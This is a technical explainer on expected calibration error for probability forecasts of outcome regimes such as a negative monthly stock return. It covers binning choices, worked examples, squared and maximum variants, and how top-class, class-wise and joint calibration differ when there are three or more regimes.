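# Expected calibration error for coarse outcome regimes: binning, bias and when the metric misleads

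## Forecasting whether a return will be negative, and what calibration means

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a forecaster's stated probabilities are, on average, from the frequencies with which the events occur. Machine learning researchers routinely report it, but it applies equally well to an economist who says in March that there is a 45% chance of a negative stock market return in April. Nobody can tell from April's return alone whether 45% was a good forecast, because both a rise and a fall are consistent with it. To check the forecaster, we have to collect many such forecasts and compare them, as a group, with what the market did.

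The economist forecasts only whether the return will be negative. A return can take any value, and a threshold at zero turns it into a yes-or-no event. A regime is one of the few broad categories that thresholds make from a numerical outcome. One threshold makes two regimes, and two thresholds, say at −1% and +1%, make three: a fall, a flat market and a rise. Analysts also set thresholds in units of standard deviation, so a bad month might be one with a return more than one standard deviation below zero. Outside finance, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, similarly group tomorrow's maximum temperature into 5°C intervals. (Econometricians often use "regime" for a hidden state of the market that they have to infer, whereas here the return itself shows which regime occurred.) The base rate of a regime is the share of all cases in which it occurred. If an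 index fell in 40 of 100 months, the base rate of a negative return was 0.40.

The thresholds must be set before the outcome is known. If they are measured in standard deviations of each month's own forecast, starting from that month's forecast mean, anyone who assumes a normal distribution will give the lowest regime (more than one standard deviation below the mean) a probability of 0.16 every month, whatever they think about the market. With a unit fixed in advance, such as long-run volatility, the probability can vary with the forecast.

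### Calibration as a condition on frequencies

Most of the early work on checking probabilities came from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes by stated probability and compared each class with how often it rained. The two were related, but not closely enough for the forecaster to keep using the scale unchanged. The US National Weather Service has routinely issued probabilities of rain since 1965, according to Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*. They knew of no other field at the time that regularly gave the public probability forecasts. They also asked two forecasters in Denver for temperature ranges that should contain the actual temperature 50% and 75% of the time. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time, about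 as close as can be expected with a sample of that size. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

"Reliable" was the meteorologists' word for what statisticians came to call calibrated. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, puts the condition in terms of long-run proportions: of the events to which the forecaster gives 30%, 30% happen. In symbols, for every probability p that the forecaster uses,

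P(regime occurs | forecast = p) = p.

The economist's forecasts are calibrated if the return is negative in 45% of the months with a forecast of 45%, in 35% of the months with a forecast of 35%, and so on for every forecast the economist uses. Getting the overall share right is not enough. Suppose the economist forecasts 35% in half the months and 45% in the other half, and the return is negative in 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. The average forecast and the base rate are both 40%, but each forecast is off by 15 percentage points.

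Much of the condition's appeal is that it does not refer to the "true" probability for any particular month, which nobody can see even if it exists. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that only outcomes are visible, so a forecaster cannot be scored on distance from the true probability. Dawid goes further and doubts that a true probability has much practical meaning, since different forecasters would disagree about which days count as alike.

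Two forecasters can give different probabilities for the same month and both be calibrated. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of month, one in which returns are negative 30% of the time and another in which they are negative 50% of the time. A forecaster who can tell the kinds apart says 0.30 or 0.50, while one who can't says 0.40 every month. Both are calibrated because each probability matches the frequency of negative returns in the months that received it, but the two forecasters group the months differently. The second forecaster only repeats the base rate, which DeGroot and Fienberg call calibrated but clearly useless.

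Calibration lets a user take a forecast "at face value", in DeGroot and Fienberg's phrase. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1, and being without it in the rain brings a loss of 0.9, so someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry it whenever that probability was at least 0.1. For someone who has only a calibrated forecast, the best rule is to apply the same threshold to the forecast. An investor deciding whether to pay for protection against a fall faces the same kind of choice. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, the investor first has to work out how often returns have been negative when the forecast was 45%.

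Calibration has to be checked against the forecaster's record, because the forecaster's own confidence is no help. Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability and updates on each outcome must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and would be foolish to feel so sure, and Dawid regards this conflict as a problem for the theory of rational belief.

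A forecasting record can be judged by its calibration or by scoring each forecast separately. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the regime occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.45 for a negative return scores 0.3025 if the return is negative and 0.2025 if it is not. Brier's original version sums over all the categories, which doubles the score when there are two. If the return is negative 45% of the time, forecasting 0.45 scores 0.2475 on average and forecasting 0.50 scores 0.2500. The score favors the honest forecast, as Brier intended, but here only by 0.0025.

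### Why honest forecasts of a negative return crowd together

Rain forecasters can use most of the probability scale, saying 0.05 on many days and 0.90 on some. Someone forecasting the sign of a stock return has to stay within a narrower range.

Suppose the return R is roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the volatility. Then R = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The return is negative exactly when Z is less than −μ/σ, so

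P(R < 0) = Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that Z falls below z. Only the ratio of mean to volatility matters. For small ratios the probability is about 0.5 − 0.4 × μ/σ, so a ratio of 0.1 takes about four percentage points off an even chance.

For a broad stock index, reasonable round numbers for a single day are a mean return of 0.03% and a volatility of 1%. The ratio of mean to volatility is 0.03, and the probability of a negative return is 0.49. That probability is 0.44 for a month, with a mean of 0.7% and a volatility of 4.5%, and 0.31 for a year, with a mean of 8% and a volatility of 16%. It falls as the horizon lengthens because the mean grows in proportion to time, while the volatility grows roughly with the square root of time.

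These are typical values, and a forecaster will want to depart from them when conditions change. Volatility is the obvious thing to respond to, since it is much easier to predict than the mean. The table holds the monthly mean at 0.7% and varies volatility from very calm to very rough markets. The last column covers a different regime, a return below −4.5%, which is one typical standard deviation below zero.

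| Monthly volatility | Probability of a return below zero | Probability of a return below −4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 4.5% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 9% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

When volatility more than triples, the forecast probability of a negative return changes by only eight percentage points, while that of a large fall rises from 1 in 50 to more than 1 in 4. The forecasts of a negative return crowd together because the threshold is near the middle of the distribution, where a change in volatility moves little probability across it. The crowding is worse at the daily horizon, where raising volatility from 0.5% to 2% moves the forecast only from 0.476 to 0.494.

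*Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 2006) shows that predictable volatility makes the sign of returns predictable, as long as the expected return μ is not zero. When μ is zero, the formula gives a one-half probability of a negative return at any volatility. When μ is positive, higher volatility raises that probability towards one half but never above it.

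Forecasting outside this narrow range therefore requires a strong view about the mean return. At a volatility of 4.5%, a forecast of 0.25 implies an expected return of about 3.0% for the month, more than four times the usual figure. A forecast of 0.80 implies an expected loss of 3.8%. A forecaster may occasionally have good grounds for such a view, but one who claims to have them every month is probably overconfident.

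The 0.44 figure assumes normally distributed returns, but actual returns have fatter tails. With the same monthly mean and volatility, a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed choice, lowers the probability of a negative return to 0.42. Skewness can move it further in either direction, and a skewed distribution with a positive mean can put more than half its probability below zero. These changes shift all the forecasts in a similar way, so they don't spread them out much. Most realistic monthly forecasts will still be around 0.4, which puts nearly all of them into one or two of the ten equal-width bins often used to compute ECE.

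### Asking for the probability, or reading it off a distribution

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a regime, such as a negative return, directly, or can forecast the whole distribution of returns, from which others can calculate the probability of a return below zero. Murphy and Winkler thought a whole distribution was the ideal forecast for a continuous quantity like temperature, but too slow to produce and too awkward to report to the public. In practice, forecasters often give a few quantiles instead.

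Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, study forecasts of whether the next value in a series will be lower than the current one. They call a forecaster parity calibrated if the probabilities for that event match its long-run frequencies. For a series of prices, a lower next value means a negative return, ignoring dividends. If the series instead consists of monthly returns, the event is that next month's return will be below this month's, whether or not it is negative.

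Calculating the probability from a set of quantiles requires some interpolation. In their supplement, Chung and colleagues fit a normal curve between each pair of neighbouring quantiles and use it to calculate the probability below the threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a median return of 0.7% and a 25th percentile of −2.3%. These points are 0.674 standard deviations apart on a normal curve, so the fitted volatility is 3.0/0.674, or about 4.45%, and the probability of a negative return is Φ(−0.7/4.45), again 0.44.

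A good forecast distribution often fails to give good probabilities for every event defined on it. Chung and colleagues trained a model to forecast the distribution of air pressure in the German city of Jena. It was nearly perfect by the usual test for distributions, which checks whether a share p of outcomes falls below each forecast p-quantile, with an average error of 0.018. But the probabilities of a fall in pressure that they read off the same forecasts had a calibration error of 0.349. Treated as yes-or-no predictions, these probabilities were right only 40% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A second model, trained directly on whether the pressure fell, had a calibration error of 0.026. Averaged over seven weather series, the errors were 0.279 for the read-off probabilities and 0.025 for the direct ones.

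The gap may not be the same size for returns, because their threshold stays at zero, whereas the threshold in the weather data is the last reading and moves at every step. Probabilities read off in the same way from their forecasts of Covid-19 cases, which came from an ensemble of research groups, had a much smaller error of 0.060. But even with a fixed threshold, forecasts can have calibrated quantiles and still give miscalibrated probabilities of a negative return. Suppose monthly returns, in units of standard deviation, always follow a standard normal distribution. A forecaster tosses a coin each month. On heads, the forecast is an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted up by one unit. On tails, the copy is shifted down instead. Over many months, every forecast quantile has the right share of outcomes below it, because the errors after heads and after tails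 cancel exactly. However, the forecast probability of a negative return is 0.33 after heads and 0.67 after tails, while the actual frequency is 0.50 after both.

The effect of a distribution error on a regime's probability also depends on where in the distribution the error lies. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 cases drawn at random from US stocks. They asked for the expected return in the next month and for the 10th and 90th percentiles. The range between the percentiles should have contained 80% of the outcomes but contained about 69%, with 19% of returns above the 90th percentile and 11% below the 10th. An error in the upper tail makes little difference to the probability of a negative return. The model's overestimate of the mean matters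 more. Its average forecast was 2.0%, and the stocks returned 1.12%. For a stock with a monthly volatility of 12%, that would lower the probability of a negative return from 0.46 to 0.43. This difference of three percentage points is a large part of the eight-point range that the index forecasts covered when volatility more than tripled.

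## Computing expected calibration error for one regime

If a forecaster's probabilities were three points too low every month, that one number would describe the whole error. Usually some forecasts are too high and others too low, by different amounts. Expected calibration error averages the sizes of these errors and ignores their direction. With unlimited data it would be

population ECE = E|P(Y = 1 | f) − f|.

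Here f is the forecast probability of a negative return, and Y is 1 if the return is negative and 0 otherwise. P(Y = 1 | f) is the frequency of negative returns among all months with forecast f. The bars take the absolute value of the difference, and E averages it over months, so common forecasts count more than rare ones. The forecaster described earlier, whose 35% and 45% forecasts were each off by 15 percentage points in opposite directions, has a population ECE of 0.15.

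### Why forecasts need bins

With a finite record, the natural substitute is to group months by their exact forecast and take the share of negative returns in each group. This works when a forecaster uses a few round numbers many times each, but not when a model calculates 0.4382 one month and never produces that number again. That month's return was either negative or not, so the observed frequency for 0.4382 is 1 or 0, and the forecast appears to be off by 0.56 or 0.44, however good it was.

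*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the forecaster reports each one exactly, so the population ECE is zero. But no two forecasts are the same, so every case forms its own group, and each forecast differs from its 0-or-1 outcome by at least 1/3. The ECE computed from the sample is the average of these differences, about 0.48. Collecting more data doesn't help, because each new forecast starts a new group.

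Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call the intuitive definition of calibration "meaningless" when no forecast ever repeats. They solve this by restricting the forecaster to a fixed list of probabilities, which they consider a minor restriction because many weather forecasters use only one decimal place. Binning instead lets the forecaster give any probability and groups similar forecasts afterwards. For example, forecasts of 0.4382 and 0.4417 go into the same bin, and the outcomes in that bin give a single frequency estimate for all its forecasts.

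### The calculation

Binned ECE is the usual estimate of population ECE:

binned ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean forecast in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, n is the number of all forecasts, and the sum runs over the bins.

As a running example, suppose an economist has made 200 monthly forecasts of a negative return, nearly 17 years' worth, and has used only three probabilities. The forecast was 0.25 in 40 months, 0.35 in 100 and 0.45 in 60. Returns were negative in 12, 33 and 30 of those months. The calculation has five steps:

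1. Choose the event. Here it is a return below zero, so the outcome is 1 for a negative return and 0 for any other.
2. Sort the forecasts into bins. Ten equal-width bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) put the three probabilities into three separate bins and leave seven empty.
3. In each bin, average the forecasts and average the outcomes. The average of the outcomes is the observed frequency, which in the first group is 12/40, or 0.30.
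4. Subtract the mean forecast from the observed frequency to get the gap. A positive gap means that negative returns were more common than the economist said.
5. Drop the signs, multiply each gap by the bin's share of all forecasts, and add.

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Negative returns | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of forecasts | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
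| 0.2–0.3 | 40 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 100 | 0.35 | 33 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 60 | 0.45 | 30 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| All | 200 | 0.36 | 75 | 0.375 | +0.015 | 1.00 | **0.035** |

A reliability diagram plots the table's observed frequencies against its mean forecasts, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first and third points would be above it and the second slightly below. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that such a plot does not show how many forecasts are in each bin. Readers need those counts to calculate ECE, so they are worth printing.

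Binning changes nothing in this example, because each occupied bin contains a single probability. Grouping by exact forecast would also give 0.035. But suppose the economist had adjusted every forecast by a different tiny amount, none larger than 0.001, so that no two were equal. Grouping by exact forecast would then give about 0.45, while the binned figure would still be 0.035. (It would change with other bins, even for the same forecasts.)

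### What 0.035 means

On average over the 200 months, the observed frequency was 3.5 percentage points away from the forecast. We can also count the error in months. The forecasts implied 10, 35 and 27 negative returns in the three groups, and the actual counts were 12, 33 and 30. The differences of 2, 2 and 3 add up to 7 months, and 7/200 is 0.035. If seven months had turned out differently (two fewer negative returns in the first group, two more in the second and three fewer in the third), the ECE would have been zero.

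The ECE of 3.5 points is a weighted average of the gaps in the three groups, none of which was off by exactly that amount. It does not mean that 3.5% of the forecasts were wrong, or that any particular forecast was within 3.5 points of the right probability. It also ignores the direction of the gaps, so a forecaster with the same three gaps reversed would have the same ECE. Someone who has to act on the forecasts needs the individual gaps. For example, an investor who buys protection whenever the probability of a negative return is at least 0.28 would have gone without it in all 40 months with a forecast of 0.25, even though returns were negative in 30% of them.

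The economist's expected calibration error of 0.035 describes one sample and could differ in another. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually score above zero on 200 forecasts by chance.

The last row of the table compares the mean forecast with the base rate. They differ by only 0.015, because the negative gap in the middle group partly cancels the positive gaps in the other two. ECE can never be smaller than this overall difference, and it equals the difference when all the gaps have the same sign. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, report a case where the two are nearly equal. Every Friday they asked Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, whether the Nasdaq-100 index would close lower four weeks later. Over 88 weeks the mean forecast was 0.48, the index closed lower in 38% of cases, and the ECE, with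 ten equal-width bins, was 0.10. The overall difference was also about 0.10, so there was little cancelling between bins, and the forecast probabilities were too high nearly everywhere.

### Where the name and the recipe come from

Brier was already sorting rain forecasts into classes in 1950, but the weighted average of absolute differences came from game theory. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies two players who meet repeatedly and forecast each other's next move. A player's "calibration score" takes the absolute difference between each forecast and the frequency that followed it, without binning, and weights it by how often the player used that forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that a player who randomizes the forecasts in the right way can bring the score to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Hartline and colleagues credit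 ECE to this paper. The original score sums the differences over all possible moves, so with two outcomes it counts every gap twice, and the running example would score 0.07.

In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht named the weighted average of the gaps "expected calibration error" and the largest gap "maximum calibration error". They used both to test their method for correcting a classifier's probabilities. In one simulation, the method reduced the expected error from 0.28 to 0.03 and the maximum error from 0.52 to 0.09. They sorted the predictions into ten bins, but their definition doesn't specify whether the bins had equal widths or equal numbers of cases.

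Guo and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks, using 15 equal-width bins. They scored only the highest probability the network gave to any category, which makes more difference with three regimes than with two. ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. On a set of images in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an older design with five layers. A one-parameter correction reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%. According to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022), ECE with 15 equal-width bins had become the most popular measure of calibration error.

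Roelofs and colleagues object to the name, though, and prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated". In probability theory, an expectation is an average over a whole distribution, like the E in the population formula. Binned ECE is an average over one finite sample, and another 200 months of forecasts from the same economist would produce a different number. Roelofs and colleagues call the population quantity the "true calibration error". The economist's 0.035 is an estimate of it and may be too high or too low.

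### How recent forecasting benchmarks define it

The Prophet Arena benchmark asks language models for the probabilities of future events, using questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) first define ECE by grouping questions with exactly the same forecast. Because exact repeats are rare, they then switch to bins, and they write that the binned version "is what most prior work simply calls 'ECE.'" Their results use ten bins. For questions resolved before October 11, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market's prices.

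The paper's definition of the binned version doesn't specify that the bins have equal widths. Equal widths are the default in the documentation of the benchmark's code, ai-prophet's *src.pm_rank.model.calibration*. The code also has a setting, switched on by default, that weights events by the number of yes-or-no questions they contain, whereas the paper's formula counts every question equally. This could matter a good deal, because the 1,367 events contain 72,136 questions, an average of 53 each. An analyst with forecasts for 500 stocks in some months and 50 in others must likewise choose whether to give equal weight to every forecast or to every month.

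It can also be unclear which event a paper is scoring. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five language models on 300 Kalshi questions and describes ECE as the gap between confidence and accuracy. The formula does not give the number of bins, but a table of results shows ten, with the mean forecast, the "accuracy" and the number of questions in each. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, the accuracies and counts imply 121 correct answers out of 300, or 40%. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 69%, and 40% is the share of questions that resolved to "yes". So the column must contain the frequency of "yes", and the reported ECE of 0.120 measures the calibration of the probability of "yes". Recalculating it from the table on that basis gives 0.120 again. (Nel subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive gap there means the forecasts were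 too high.)

The bin edges need a rule because people and language models often forecast round numbers, which can fall exactly on an edge. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) includes the upper edge of each bin, as Guo and colleagues do, so a forecast of exactly 0.30 goes in the same bin as 0.25, not 0.35. Read literally, this rule leaves a forecast of exactly 0 without a bin. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by including both edges of the first bin.

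Most of these choices are harmless if the analyst makes them before seeing the results. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) pre-registered an ECE measure as part of a plan to test models that read news about S&P 500 stocks. A full description can be short, as in this one for the running example: "ECE for a return below zero, from 200 equally weighted monthly forecasts in ten equal-width bins that include their upper edges, using absolute gaps: 0.035."

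### Squared gaps and the largest gap

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more influence. For the running example,

0.20 × 0.05² + 0.50 × 0.02² + 0.30 × 0.05² = 0.00145.

The middle group, with a gap of −0.02, contributes 29% of the ordinary ECE but only 14% of the squared version. Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper uses squared gaps and identifies the result as the calibration part of the Brier score. *CHAIN* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, reports the squared version as "reliability", next to the ordinary ECE.

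The square root of 0.00145 is 0.038, which is back on the probability scale. Roelofs and colleagues use this root version in their experiments because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions, which they expect to do more harm. With the same bins, the root is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, and they are equal only if all the gaps are the same size.

All three versions are called ECE. Yang and colleagues define it with absolute gaps but square the gaps in a worked example in their appendix, about a forecaster who only forecasts 0 or 1 and is occasionally wrong. If this forecaster is wrong 10% of the time after either forecast, the absolute version is 0.10 and the squared version is 0.01. A surprisingly low ECE may therefore only mean that the gaps were squared and the root was not taken.

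Maximum calibration error is the largest absolute gap in any bin. In the running example it is 0.05, shared by the first and third groups. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst error may matter more than the average one. However, it ignores the number of forecasts in a bin, so one or two cases can determine the result. In Nel's table, the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 for the model Kimi-K2 has only two questions. Both resolved to "no", which produced a gap of 0.47. Those two questions would have set the maximum if the model's top bin, with 61 questions, had not had a larger gap of 0.57. *CHAIN* guards against this problem by taking the maximum only over bins with at least five forecasts.

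## Three or more regimes: which probability is scored

A forecast for three regimes has three probabilities, and an analyst who wants a single ECE has to choose which to score. Suppose the thresholds are −1% and +1%, and returns are normally distributed with a mean of 0.7% and a volatility of 4.5%. The probability is then 35.3% for a fall, 17.4% for a flat market and 47.3% for a rise. An investor worried about losses wants to know whether the 35.3% is right, but the version of ECE that Guo and colleagues made popular scores the 47.3%, because it is the largest probability.

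### Four kinds of calibration

The simplest option is to check the forecast probability of one named event, such as a fall. This applies the condition from the earlier sections to that probability and ignores how the forecaster divides the rest among the other regimes.

Top-class calibration concerns only the largest probability in each forecast:

P(the most likely regime occurs | its probability is p) = p.

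Top-class ECE sorts forecasts into bins by the largest probability in each forecast, then compares those probabilities with how often the favored regime occurred. A bin can mix months when a rise was favored with months when a fall was favored. Dehkordi and colleagues, for example, plot their forecasts of a fall, no move or a rise for stocks this way.

Class-wise calibration applies the one-event condition to every regime in turn:

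P(regime i occurs | its probability is p) = p, for every regime i.

*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) defines class-wise ECE as the unweighted average of the ECEs for each regime. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) allows unequal weights, because mistakes can matter more for some classes than for others. Its example is a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumor and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The 10% clearly matters, but top-class ECE does not score it.

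Joint calibration is the most demanding condition. It groups only those months that received exactly the same list of probabilities q = (q₁, q₂, …):

P(regime i occurs | the whole forecast is q) = qᵢ, for every regime i.

Papers also call this full, canonical or strong calibration, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). To turn it into a number, we can take half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast probabilities and the true ones, and average that over all forecasts. The result is the share of probability that the forecaster puts in the wrong regimes. With two regimes it equals the ordinary population ECE. (Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, don't halve the sum, so their figure is twice as large.)

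Most of these quantities share a name because the same formula works for all but the joint version. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (2022) points out that once the analyst has named an event ("a fall occurred", "the favorite occurred"), the task is to check a yes-or-no forecast. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, object that picking the event presumes what the user will do with the forecast. For stock market regimes this seems to me less of a drawback than it sounds, since the user often has a particular event in mind, provided the analyst scores that event.

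Joint calibration avoids that choice, but it needs far more data. If a forecaster rounds every probability to the nearest 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for two regimes, 66 for three and 286 for four. A record of 200 months would leave most of the four-regime groups empty. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of classes, even just to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster from one who is far from calibrated. According to Berta and colleagues, this is why researchers commonly score only the top class.

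### What top-class ECE misses

Top-class ECE can miss a one-sided error even when there are only two regimes. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a negative return at 0.4 in half the months and 0.6 in the other half, and both figures are 0.1 too high.

| Share of months | Forecast of a negative return | True frequency | Favored regime | Its probability | Its true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
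| Half | 0.4 | 0.3 | Not negative | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.5 | Negative | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The forecaster overestimates the probability of a negative return every month, and both the ECE for that event and the overall bias are 0.10. Top-class ECE is nevertheless exactly zero. The favored regime always has a forecast probability of 0.6, but it occurs in 70% of the half of months when it is "not negative" and 50% of the half when it is "negative". The forecaster therefore underestimates the favored regime in the first half and overestimates it in the second, and these errors cancel because the regime occurs in 60% of months overall.

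With two classes, class-wise and joint calibration are equivalent, because one probability determines the other. Top-class calibration is not equivalent to them, because it treats forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 as the same. Two standard references, *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), incorrectly state that all three are equivalent when there are two classes.

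The problem does not arise in the running example because all its forecasts are below one half. The top class is always "not negative", with probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and it occurred in 70%, 67% and 50% of the months. The gaps between probability and frequency are the same as before with their signs reversed, so top-class ECE is again 0.035. The two measures can differ when some forecasts are above one half.

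Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, propose fixing this by grouping cases by the favored class as well as by its probability. In their example, a model tells half the patients that they have one disease and the other half that they have another, always with a probability of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second 100% of the time. Top-class ECE is zero, but grouping by class as well gives 0.4. In the two-regime example above, the same change brings the figure back to 0.10.

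Real models show a milder form of this. Gupta and Ramdas tested an image classifier on photographs in ten categories. Among predictions with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the overall hit rate was close to the average probability of 0.545. But within that range, the model was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one category and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four such networks, the repaired ECE was often two to three times the top-class ECE.

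Kull and colleagues found something similar after applying temperature scaling, the one-parameter correction that Guo and colleagues had used. A statistical test at the 1% level did not reject top-class calibration for the corrected network, but the same kind of test rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The network had systematic errors in opposite directions for two of its ten categories. A single parameter makes all the probabilities more or less extreme together, so it cannot raise one category and lower another.

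The choice of measure can also change which correction method has the lower calibration error. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) compared two methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One pooled all the classes and replaced each probability with the hit rate in its bin, and the other did this separately for each class. The pooled method had the lower top-class ECE, at 0.015 compared with 0.083. When they computed the error class by class, the separate method had the lower error, at 0.156 compared with 0.181.

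With three regimes, top-class ECE also does not depend on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability between the two less likely outcomes. In the typical month at the start of this section, the favorite is a rise, at 47.3%. A forecaster could swap the probabilities of a fall and a flat market without changing top-class ECE. Vaicenavicius and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car. One classifier gives a 90% chance that the road is empty and a 10% chance of a person, and another gives the same 90% but a 10% chance of an animal. The car may need to respond differently in the two cases, but the top-class score is the same.

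Joint calibration implies both class-wise and top-class calibration, but class-wise calibration does not imply top-class calibration. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, nonetheless ranks top-class calibration as the weakest of the three conditions, class-wise as stronger and joint as the strongest. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 cases and three classes. Every class is calibrated, yet in the 20 cases where the most probable class has a probability of 0.40, it is right only 35% of the time. The class-wise check groups all the cases that give a class 0.40, including those in which another class has 0.60. The top-class check keeps only the cases in which 0.40 is the largest probability, and these can have a different hit rate.

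### What survives when regimes are merged

Forecasters often use finer regimes than the user needs. Suppose the forecast covers a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, and an investor only wants the probability of a negative return. The natural step is to add the first two probabilities. If the forecasts are jointly calibrated, the sum is calibrated too. For any set A of regimes,

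P(Y in A | forecast = q) = Σ P(Y = i | forecast = q) = Σ qᵢ, where both sums run over the regimes i in A.

Averaging this over all forecasts with the same sum s gives P(Y in A | sum = s) = s.

Class-wise calibration gives no such guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, but whose sum may be far from the true frequency of "cat or dog". The next table shows how this can happen with a forecaster who uses four forecasts equally often. Each list gives the values for large fall, small fall, small rise and large rise, in that order.

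| Forecast | True probabilities | Forecast of a negative return | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The forecaster gives a large fall a probability of 0.2 in the first two rows, where the true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.15, which average 0.20. In the other two rows the forecast is 0.4 and the true probabilities are 0.35 and 0.45, which average 0.40. The errors cancel in the same way for the other three regimes, so every class has an ECE of zero. But the merged forecast of a negative return is wrong by 0.1 in every row, and its ECE is 0.10.

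The errors cancel for a single regime because rows with opposite errors share the same probability. A forecast of 0.2 for a large fall appears both in a row where both kinds of fall are more likely than stated and in a row where both are less likely. Adding the probabilities of the two kinds of fall gives each row a different total, which separates the rows, and the errors reappear at double the size.

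Four regimes allow seven yes-or-no questions, if we count an event and its opposite as one. Four concern a single regime, and three split the regimes into two pairs. In this example the forecaster is calibrated on six of the seven, including whether the market will make a large move in either direction. The forecaster fails only on whether the return will be negative, which is probably what most investors would ask first. Gopalan and colleagues call calibration on all such questions "subset calibration".

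With three regimes, merging two of them cannot cause this problem. Any pair is the complement of the third, so if the forecasts for a rise are calibrated, those for "a fall or a flat market" are too. Class-wise calibration then covers every yes-or-no question about the regimes, but it is still weaker than joint calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a forecaster with six equally common forecasts over three classes that passes both the top-class and the class-wise checks. When it forecasts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true probabilities are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). If the classes are a fall, a flat market and a rise, this forecast implies an average gain of 0.2% for a position that loses 4% in a fall, breaks even in a flat market and gains 1% in a rise. The position actually loses 0.2% on average.

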